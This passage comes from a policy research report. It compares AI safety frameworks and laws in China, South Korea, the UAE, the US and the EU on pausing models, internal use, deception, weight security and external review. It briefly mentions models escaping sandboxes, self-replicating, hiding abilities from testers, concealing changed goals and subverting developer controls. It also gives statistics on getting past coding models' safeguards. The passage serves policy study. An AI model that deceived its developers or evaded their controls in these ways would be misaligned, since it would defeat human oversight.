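The framework matters more as a plan for later rules. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) records the launch of version 3.0 in September 2026, so the guidance is changing faster than the standards based on it.

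Binding law has meanwhile stayed close to content and consumer protection. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the CAC had not hurried to write new binding law after its generative AI rules and had worked through TC260 instead. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued another binding regulation, which covered AI companions and included a ban on virtual partners for minors.

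The December 2024 commitments are the Chinese industry's own promises. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, agreed to assess models before release and to keep testing them with red teams and alignment checks. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the wording so close to the Seoul commitments that the Chinese text was probably modelled on them. The Chinese text also has clauses on data security, infrastructure and open-source projects, but it omits the central Seoul promise, to set thresholds for severe risk and decide in advance what to do when a model crosses them.

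The commitments have more state support than a typical industry pledge. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry organised them. Singer notes that an earlier pledge by the same alliance became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. An update in July 2025 added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. The results so far are modest. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

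### The five provisions under Chinese rules

A covered service can't legally launch in China without registration, which gives the state a stronger power to withhold a model than any clause in a company's framework. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, according to Outlook India. But the assessment can't replace a non-deployment commitment because it covers the wrong risks. A model could pass all 31 tests and still build cyberattacks on request, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's evaluation. The measures also regulate services, and a company that only publishes weights for others to run may not be providing one.

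China's draft export controls from October 2026 come much closer to supplying the missing provisions. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the AI technologies that China's commerce and science ministries would ban companies from exporting. They include systems with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes (isolated test environments) or replicating themselves. The controls would set a state capability threshold with a fixed consequence, which OpenAI's Critical level does not provide for release.

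But the draft has large gaps as a safety rule. It would stop a company from transferring such a system abroad, but not from offering it in China, using it internally or training a stronger one. It would also exclude technology that is already public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI would get streamlined procedures such as automatic licences. The commerce ministry gave misuse and human control as reasons for the proposal, but an export ban protects foreigners and Chinese trade secrets better than it protects people in China.

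The draft rule would also require licences for the core technology of leading models, including those with at least two trillion parameters (the individual weights). Companies must already register covered exports under an interim system that began on 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the draft's exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to release large models quickly, before the rule is final. Developers who rush to publish weights would have less time to test them.

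None of these rules requires a company to pause training. An ethics committee could refuse to approve a project, but it reviews the project before work proceeds, when nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do.

Chinese law leaves a gap on internal use because Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore use an unreleased model to write its security software without registering the model. The ethics and agent rules may apply, but neither sets conditions for giving staff broad access to a new model.

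The state does restrict the use of AI within its own organisations. In early 2026 it moved quickly to limit the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, mainly because of data security concerns. These limits apply to customers of AI, so they would not have covered an accident like OpenAI's at a private laboratory.

On misalignment, Chinese guidance and the agent rules refer to loss of control more explicitly than many US frameworks do. But no binding rule yet specifies a test for deception or a test result that would require action.

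Protection of model weights depends on general cybersecurity law, which China revised in October 2025 to include language on AI risk monitoring and assessment. No Chinese rule in the table requires stronger security for more dangerous models. The export controls would stop a company from giving its weights to a foreigner, but they would not make the weights harder to steal.

State rules substitute best for provisions on external review. A US developer can usually choose whether outsiders test its model, while a Chinese provider must satisfy a regulator before a public launch. State bodies also test for some severe risks without being legally required to. Zhang and colleagues describe a CAICT study of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. CAICT rated two of them high-risk, partly because non-professionals could often use them to produce complete attack code.

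State review doesn't make a company accountable to the public, however. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to publish them. Z.ai removed its public ledger of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. A Chinese regulator may know much more about Z.ai's models than outsiders do, in which case the lack of a published framework is little evidence of what the company has told the state.

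### South Korea and the UAE

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold the government sets by decree, currently 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

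These duties overlap with frontier safety frameworks, and unlike the Chinese content rules, they concern the safety of powerful models in general. But they leave the company to decide which risks are too great. The act does not require a promise to withhold or pause, a test for deception, graded protection of model weights or an outside audit. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines.

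The threshold of 10²⁶ operations probably excludes Korean models for now. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates that put only three models above it, none of them Korean: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The real number is probably higher, because developers rarely publish the figure.

In Korea, the dates are stronger evidence against the idea that companies omit provisions because state rules cover them. Naver published its framework in June 2024, and the National Assembly did not pass the act until that December, so the act can't be why Naver omitted weight security. The act also doesn't specifically require weight security.

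The UAE appears to have no comparable law. It has a national AI strategy, data-protection legislation and a non-binding AI charter, none of which requires a developer to assess a model for catastrophic risk or to restrict its use. US export licences for advanced chips impose security conditions on G42, which may have encouraged it to write security rules. But those conditions mainly protect the chips and wouldn't explain G42's pause clause or its promise of annual audits.

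Of the two Abu Dhabi signatories of the Seoul commitments, G42 wrote a framework with most of the provisions found in US ones, while the Technology Innovation Institute had not published a framework by December 2025. Both work in the UAE, which has no frontier AI law, so regulation can't explain the difference or why G42 left out subjects such as internal use and misalignment.

### What US and EU law requires

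California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Since 1 January 2026 they have had to publish a framework and follow it. Several of the law's requirements correspond to the five provisions:

- The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
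- It must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets round oversight. The company also sends summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.
- It must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards, and how it secures unreleased weights.
- The company must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

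California's law mostly requires a description, so a company can comply with a weak arrangement if it describes it accurately. CSIS reports that legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it from the final text. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, went through a similar change. Its maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, three times California's. Illinois kept the duty in S.B. 315, which CSIS described in mid-2026 as recently approved, so at least one state would require the outside evaluation that most US companies leave optional.

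Federal testing is voluntary. CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for early government access. Washington has also used export controls to restrict dangerous models, blocking access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable on 12 June for people who aren't US citizens. Like the Chinese draft, this restriction limits who gets the models and doesn't stop further development.

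The EU asks for more in its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes a measure that makes "go/no-go decisions for model development, release, and use" depend on whether the risks are acceptable. This one rule covers non-deployment, pausing and internal use, although the company still judges which risks are acceptable.

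Signatories must also define risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They must estimate when their models might pass the highest tier they have reached. Loss of control is one of the four risks they must address. The code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. The second exception could be easy to use while evaluators are scarce.

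European law may apply to Chinese developers more directly than California's or Korea's. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ training operations, and they apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2×10²⁵, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one.

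Foreign law also seems to have helped produce DeepSeek's policy, the first framework from a leading Chinese company. The policy's title uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", and its four risk areas, which range from cyberattacks to loss of control, closely match the EU code's. OpenAI groups the risk tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework under the same headings. DeepSeek may instead have copied the list from other companies or from the Shanghai framework.

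### Which US provisions came before the law

All nine US frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison were public before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic published its first policy two years before California's governor signed the bill. CSIS found that the successful state bills were the modest ones that matched existing industry practice. It attributes the similarity to years of shared work by the same companies, academics and advocacy groups. The law now requires US companies to keep their frameworks, but it does not explain why they first wrote them.

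Promises to pause or withhold a model came entirely from companies and voluntary summits. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS compared revived the requirement. Anthropic was therefore free to drop its pause pledge, which it did in February 2026. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification, but it sets no standard for how good the justification must be.

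Provisions for weight security also predate the law. Anthropic had graded security levels in 2023, and California's requirement to describe protections for unreleased weights is weaker than the provisions Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had already written. Anthropic's annual compliance audit is also voluntary.

Legal influence is clearest in the provisions on internal use and loss of control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered some internal agents in April 2025, months before SB 53. But OpenAI's separate legal framework closely follows the law's wording on models that circumvent oversight. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, dates that document to 28 May 2026. Meta's framework covered neither internal use nor loss of control until the legal deadlines approached, so the law is a likely cause of those additions.

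The comparison with China therefore depends on the date. In late 2025, most of the US lead consisted of voluntary provisions that appeared in neither Chinese company policies nor Chinese law. By mid-2026, some of the newest US provisions were partly required by law, and Chinese developers had no comparable rule pushing them to publish such provisions.

### A requirement for Chinese frameworks

Zhang and colleagues argue that China could close much of this gap with powers it already has. Their proposal starts from China's system for emergencies such as earthquakes and epidemics, which has four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. A frontier framework fits the first two phases. A company prepares by deciding which abilities would require stronger safeguards, and gets early warning by testing regularly for those abilities.

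Regulators could enforce the missing provisions through the registration system, which already requires documents and tests before a launch. They could add a safety framework to the documents and dangerous-capability evaluations to the tests. At a minimum, the framework would set several thresholds beyond the current model's abilities and state which safeguards the company would add at each one. Companies could run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing tests and report the results.

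A provider registering a new chatbot might, for example, submit a threshold for helping novices make a known pathogen and promise to restrict access and strengthen weight security once tests showed the model had reached it. If tests showed that its next model had reached the threshold, the regulator could refuse registration until those safeguards were in place. Regulators could let companies set their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe the safeguards themselves. China could also write the duty into a future AI law. One proposal by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences already includes pre-planned risk management.

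Kodama (2025), writing separately from his co-authors, argues that Chinese regulators can surely make companies write a safety policy and run some biological tests, since they already make them prove that their models resist a long list of censorship risks. He notes that California, New York and the EU have settled on frameworks and writes, "All China has to do is copy their homework." He adds that binding rules would make China's appeals for international cooperation on AI safety more credible in Washington.

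The legal argument is convincing for public services, but it has several weaknesses:

- Registration doesn't cover a model that only employees use, and its application to published weights is uncertain. Those are the cases where a framework would add most to existing Chinese law.
- A regulator that can check for forbidden answers may not be able to judge a dangerous ability. The tests need specialists who can draw out everything a model can do, and Sheehan and Singer consider China's system for evaluating frontier risks less developed than America's.
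- The documents might go to the regulator and never be published. Outsiders would then know no more about a company's thresholds than they do now.
- Chinese companies would have the same reason as US ones to keep their promises vague, and they would face a regulator with far more power over their business.

Zhang and colleagues accept that frameworks work badly against dangers nobody has foreseen, and that they depend on good tests and on companies following their own rules. A system that combines company self-assessment with state control could have the faults of both, such as rigid requirements from the regulator and under-reporting by companies.

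The political obstacles may be larger than the legal ones. In April 2026, while legal scholars were proposing drafts of a general AI law, articles in Chinese state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one. Adding a document to registration would be easier than passing a law, but regulators could have done so throughout 2025 and 2026 and didn't. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may introduce graded rules for published weights instead. Those rules would address a more immediate question for Chinese developers than a general framework would.

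DeepSeek published its policy without a Chinese mandate, which weakens the argument that only the state can get Chinese companies to write frameworks. A mandate could still be useful, because DeepSeek can revise or abandon its policy at will, and Z.ai and Alibaba can decline to write one.

### The five provisions by jurisdiction

The table shows whether a state rule requires each provision for severe risks. "Partial" means a binding rule covers only some cases, or requires a description or general assessment without a fixed standard. The US column combines state laws, including New York's, which applies from 2027.

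| Provision | China | South Korea | UAE | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding or pausing | Partial: registration can block public services, but mainly over content; no pause rule | Partial: large models need risk reduction, with no stopping point | None known | Partial: companies describe how they decide on release; no duty to pause | Yes: decisions on development and release depend on acceptable risk |
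| Internal use | Partial: ethics review of projects; unreleased models exempt from registration | Partial: general duties across a system's life | None known | Partial: companies describe and report their handling of the risk | Yes: decisions on use depend on acceptable risk |
| Misalignment and deception | Partial: general duties for agents; mandatory standard in preparation | No specific criterion | None known | Partial: companies report serious deception by a model | Partial: loss of control needs risk tiers, which companies define |
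| Weight security | Partial: general cybersecurity law; no graded levels | No specific rule | None known | Partial: companies describe protections for unreleased weights | Partial: companies name the attackers they must stop; no fixed levels |
| External review | Partial: state assessment of public services, mainly for content | Partial: results go to the ministry | None known | Disclosure in California and New York; required in Illinois | Yes, with two exceptions |

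## What Chinese, Gulf and Korean sources say about the risks

Chinese law deals mostly with content and users' rights, possibly because Chinese officials and developers worry less about catastrophe than Americans do. A company that thought loss of control was very unlikely would see little point in testing for deception or promising to pause.

The weight of a statement about risk depends on who makes it. A professor who warns of extinction at a conference and an engineer who comments to a newspaper speak only for themselves, but a report from a ministry's think tank may shape later rules. Much of the Chinese record available in English comes through Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and helped write the Shanghai framework, so it probably notices safety statements that others would overlook.

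### CAICT's priority list

The best evidence for a real difference is a 58-page report that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published in November 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises how CAICT ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them:

- High priority goes to severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems. CAICT gave no examples.
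- Medium priority goes to risks such as data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are likely but less severe.
- Medium-low priority goes to self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). CAICT considers these risks very severe but unlikely in the near term.
- Low priority goes to uses still at the proof-of-concept stage and to risks with limited reach.

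A chatbot that leaks customer data therefore ranks above an AI system that escapes human control. CAICT's method also seems to mark distant dangers down twice, once because the technology is immature and again because immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon.

But CAICT recommends monitoring loss of control over the long term and preparing for it technically, and a frontier safety framework is a way to prepare for abilities that models don't have yet. The ranking could explain why a Chinese company put off writing a framework, but it isn't an argument against having one.

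The ranking is also closer to US practice than it first appears, because Google likewise places its stealth threshold below its critical ones.

CAICT's comparison of safety tests is stronger evidence, because it concerns what evaluators do. CAICT found that Chinese and foreign evaluations use similar methods, but foreign ones tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A company whose tests measure compliance can't use them to tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

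In tests of coding models by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), non-experts got working cyberattack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to get round their safeguards. CAICT's report on the tests did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks. This surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those risks earlier in public.

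### Officials

Zhuang Rongwen, head of China's internet regulator, the CAC, discussed his priorities with the state news agency Xinhua in August 2024. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the kinds of misuse he wanted to prevent were leaks of personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations. None of these would qualify as a severe risk under a US frontier framework.

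Officials have since talked about severe risks more often. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the State Council's information office called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". The paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention AI. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

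The most senior statement came from Xi Jinping, who mentioned loss of control over AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, but she doubts that he meant misalignment as Western researchers understand it. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In an essay published a day earlier in the party's main theory journal, it meant preserving human judgement and power.

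Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi emphasized "inherent and secondary" risks and called for an early-warning system. She says Chinese decision-makers used to think regulating applications was enough, and saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern because those models lagged behind American ones. If she is right, China's view of the risks depended on how capable its models were, and it should move closer to the American view as they catch up.

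It is hard to infer a government's view of AI risk from its reaction to US companies, as two official Chinese statements on 14 September 2026 show. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just called for slower development of frontier models and tighter curbs on Chinese developers. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. On the same day, TC260 published version 3.0 of its safety framework and warned in it that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* points out that Amodei's essay cited the same danger.

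Chinese officials therefore rejected Amodei's proposal while accepting part of his reasoning. They had an obvious motive, since a slowdown combined with tighter curbs would have preserved the American lead. The idea of a slowdown also met hostility in the United States. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Donald Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" that same week.

### Scientists and policy advisers

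Some of the world's strongest warnings about AI have come from senior Chinese scientists. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The conference was in Shanghai and had government backing, so he was not just telling foreigners what they wanted to hear. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the UN Security Council of possible human extinction. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who advises the State Council, co-wrote an article in *Science* that raised the prospect of an irreversible loss of human control.

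Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, trace how these scholars helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents the country in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and his co-authors believe that the government backed the network mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that the network has few domestic duties. A report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, fits that account. Zeng co-led the report, in which about 40 experts proposed joint restrictions on AI in weapons-related fields and emergency procedures that could suspend experiments or halt a model's deployment. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

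These scholars work at universities and research institutes, and companies may not agree with them. Their warnings show that some Chinese experts are aware of the risk of loss of control, but they are weak evidence about why Alibaba and Z.ai have no policy on it.

Xue's case also shows that a person can fear loss of control and still oppose a slowdown. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Xue, Gao Wen and Gong Ke, all senior figures in Chinese AI, wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures. Their remarks coincided with a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong on 2 December. Tsinghua organised the forum with universities in Hong Kong and Singapore, according to 谢 (2026) in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*.

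Gao would restrict only systems that exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is a fairly strict criterion for misalignment, but unlike a capability threshold, it applies only after a system has misbehaved. A developer would also need to detect that a model has changed its goals, which is hard if the model hides the change.

### Interviews at the 2026 World AI Conference

Two fellows of the Asia Society, a US organisation, gave different accounts of Chinese AI safety after attending the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). Both accounts appear in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

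Alvin Wang Graylin spoke to staff at leading laboratories and to people close to the regulators, without naming them. He concluded that the laboratories treat safety as a duty to comply with government rules, which they already find burdensome, rather than as a research priority. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and almost none to loss of control.

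Several people told Graylin that US chip restrictions make safety worse, because laboratories short of computing power cut corners on testing. These sources want the chips, which gives them a reason to make this argument. But thorough testing does use a lot of computing power, so a company with less of it will probably run fewer tests.

He also found that Chinese laboratories think of artificial general intelligence as something "smart enough to do human work" rather than as a conscious or godlike machine. This may make talk of AI escaping human control sound like science fiction to them. But AI that can do human work could also do AI research, and several US frameworks treat the automation of that research as a danger.

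Paul Triolo was more optimistic. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and he said it has usually referred to public safety and social stability. He thought the conference showed this beginning to change, and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". He was particularly impressed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, presented safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's life, from training to use.

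The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo drew mostly on state-backed laboratories, institutes and standards bodies, and Graylin mostly on commercial developers and people near the regulators. Graylin himself noticed that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions. His evidence is more relevant to explaining what companies leave out of their policies, but it is one person's summary of private conversations.

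Other visitors heard more concern about misuse than he did. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said in Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* that many experts there feared threats were developing faster than society's defences. Those experts were speaking at safety and governance forums, so they were more worried than the industry as a whole.

### Companies on slowing down and open weights

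Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure, according to Mint. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* records that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, warned in 2023 of losing control of advanced AI, but this warning was not a promise to stop.

NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, relaying Nikkei Asia, reports that an engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected the idea of slowing down AI development because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He objected to the companies making the proposal, not to the claim that AI is dangerous, and he was not announcing company policy. Chinese developers released the 16 models in a single month that autumn, which suggests that few of them were holding back.

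A list of company promises is an unreliable guide to DeepSeek's views too. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of industry commitments in July 2025. A reader replied under their article that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had just published accounts of how they carried out the first. DeepSeek's risk policy, seventeen months later, is better evidence of its views than either its absence from the second round or the reader's reply.

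Chinese companies give reasons for releasing open weights that range from safety to sales. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, argues that security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). The July attack on Hugging Face was a good example for his argument. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, writes in the Asia Society collection that defenders turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after an American model refused to help with cyber defence.

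The same freedom helps attackers. NDTV Profit also cites a Forbes report of a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek and Kimi models, along with an older version of Claude, against as many as 100 organisations. Axios reported that Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. The company therefore seems to accept that openness has limits, despite its founder's general principle.

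Technicians at Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, described a disagreement that had little to do with danger in The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. The research team preferred open weights because of what it could build with them, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that Alibaba had kept some models closed for business reasons, and that the government had not pressured them to do the same. He reports that DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its weights.

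The Chinese government favours openness for now. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi urged his audience to "encourage open-source" in the same speech in which he mentioned loss of control. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider publishing them an unacceptable risk. Open models also spread Chinese technology abroad, so officials may have accepted a risk they recognised.

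G42 of Abu Dhabi concentrates on misuse in its framework, while Naver of South Korea names loss of control first in its own. The Technology Innovation Institute signed the Seoul commitments, but that is little evidence of its own priorities, because every signatory agreed to the same text.

### Comparing the stated views with the missing provisions

If different views of risk caused the gaps, a developer's provisions should match the risks it says it worries about. A developer worried mainly about misuse would have little use for deception tests, but it should still want thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, and it should protect its weights unless it plans to publish them. The table compares this expectation with what non-Western developers have published.

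| Provision | Would a developer worried about misuse want it? | What non-Western developers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | G42 has them; DeepSeek compares its models with rivals; Naver has none |
| Withholding a model | Yes | G42, Naver, and DeepSeek for weights |
| Pausing development | Only if someone might steal the model | G42 |
| Rules for internal use | Mainly limits on staff access | G42's security levels |
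| Criteria for misalignment | No | Naver and DeepSeek name loss of control; only DeepSeek ties it to a decision |
| Weight security | Yes, for closed models | G42 |
| External review | Probably, to test safeguards | G42 promises a yearly compliance audit |

G42 is concerned about misuse, so its pause clause applies when it cannot protect model weights from thieves who would misuse them. Its list of risks also explains why it has no rule for agents that act against their developers.

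Naver puts loss of control first among its risks but has no rule for responding to it. It is also concerned about biochemical weapons but does not promise to protect its model weights. Its stated view of risk is broader than G42's, yet its commitments are much thinner, so something other than its view of risk must account for the difference.

Low concern about loss of control would explain why Chinese companies publish no rules for internal use, although Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it manages scheming inside the company. But low concern cannot explain why Z.ai and Alibaba had no thresholds for cyberattacks, a danger that CAICT has measured in their models.

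Graylin's finding about compliance explains that gap better. A company that sees safety as obeying rules will write down what the rules require, and no Chinese rule requires thresholds. This differs from regulatory substitution, because the state isn't doing the work the companies leave out. Companies take on the regulators' priorities through the rules, so a danger that regulators leave out of the launch tests is likely to be missing from company policy too.

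Chinese writers also differ from US companies over who should stop a dangerous project. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes the risk of human extinction seriously and wants the State Council to have a legal "safety valve" that would let it suspend the development or deployment of particular AI systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. A company that expected the state to hold this power would have less reason to write a pause clause, even if it agreed with Anthropic about the danger. But the State Council doesn't yet have this power in law, and Zhou accepts that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law now.

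## How the documents changed with age, capability and resources

If the gaps come from inexperience, they should close with time. Early US frameworks would lack the provisions that non-Western ones lack now, and non-Western developers would add them when they revise their policies or when their models catch up with the leading ones. Companies short of money, staff or computing power would take longer.

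### When the US provisions appeared

The three oldest frameworks are the best test of how the documents changed with age. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024. The table shows when the five provisions appeared in each.

| Provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
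|---|---|---|---|
| Halting or withholding | September 2023; depends on competitors since February 2026 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Internal use | September 2023: monitoring and logs | By April 2025: agents used only inside the company | September 2025: safety case for large-scale use |
| Misalignment and deception | September 2023: self-replication only; February 2026: a separate threshold | December 2023: autonomy only; April 2025: research categories; May 2026: loss-of-control tier | May 2024: autonomy only; February 2025: first approach to deception; April 2026: tracked threshold |
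| Weight security | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024; a level for each threshold since February 2025 |
| External review | October 2024: expert input; by May 2025: yearly audit; February 2026: risk review | By April 2025: outside testing where feasible | General intention only |

The US frameworks included conditions for halting and stronger security for the weights of more dangerous models from the start. METR found both in all three frameworks when it first compared them in August 2024. A developer whose first policy lacks them is therefore not at a stage that the US developers went through.

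The first edition of Anthropic's policy was also unusually precise. The company would test a model every three months and whenever the model's "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger about sixfold growth before the danger threshold, so a model that narrowly stayed under the trigger could grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the threshold.

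That edition also covered internal use. For models at its next safety level, Anthropic promised to log all internal inputs and outputs, keep these records for at least 30 days, and watch for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. In 2026, Z.ai reported almost the same measures to the Future of Life Institute. If its answers are accurate, its unpublished practice is close to what Anthropic had put in writing three years earlier.

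Criteria for misalignment came later. Anthropic's first edition included a self-replication test, with a threshold of 50% success on a set of tasks. It warned that a future model might hide its abilities from testers but set no threshold for deception. OpenAI's first edition scored models on how well they operated without human supervision, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Google DeepMind's first edition covered autonomy, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* records, but the company's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) acknowledges that it was mainly about misuse.

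Google first added an approach to deceptive alignment in February 2025, the same month G42 published a framework without one, so G42 was one revision behind Google on this subject. G42 was not behind on internal use, because Google did not extend its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use until that September, a change SiliconANGLE (2025) reported as new. Inexperience is a good explanation for what G42 leaves out.

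### Non-Western documents at the same age

Age explains the gaps in Naver's framework less well. The South Korean company published it in June 2024, a few weeks after Google's first version, and could have copied any of the three US policies. The framework contains no promise to halt development and no provision for weight security.

| Document | First edition | First revision | Time between them |
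|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024 | 13 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 months |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025 | 9 months |
| Naver | June 2024 | None by December 2025 | 18 months without one |
| G42 | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | 10 months without one |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | July 2025 | Version 2.0 by November 2026 | 16 months at most |
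| DeepSeek | December 2026 | None yet | New |

By December 2025, Naver had gone longer without revising its framework than any of the three US companies had before their first revision, while G42 was still within the US companies' range. No non-Western company in the table had revised its framework, so the prediction that revisions would add the missing provisions remains untested for companies.

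The Shanghai framework is the only non-Western document here with a second version, and it does little to support the prediction. Version 1.0 already covered deception and had red lines for suspending work, so there was less to add. Version 2.0 may have softened the suspension rule. The companion that Z.ai's staff helped write omits loss of control, which the parent document includes.

DeepSeek's first policy also differs from early US ones in that its tiers depend on how a model compares with its rivals. Anthropic rejected that method in 2023, when it measured risk against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that the danger of other models would not make its own acceptable. By 2026 Anthropic had made its pause commitments depend on competitors, and Google and OpenAI had clauses that took rivals' models into account.

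A company writing its first framework in 2026 can copy the newest American ideas without first adopting the older ones. DeepSeek may also have arrived at its tiers independently, since the comparison suits a company that wants to keep publishing weights. Either way, DeepSeek may not add a pause clause as its policy matures, because US policies have been moving away from unconditional pause commitments.

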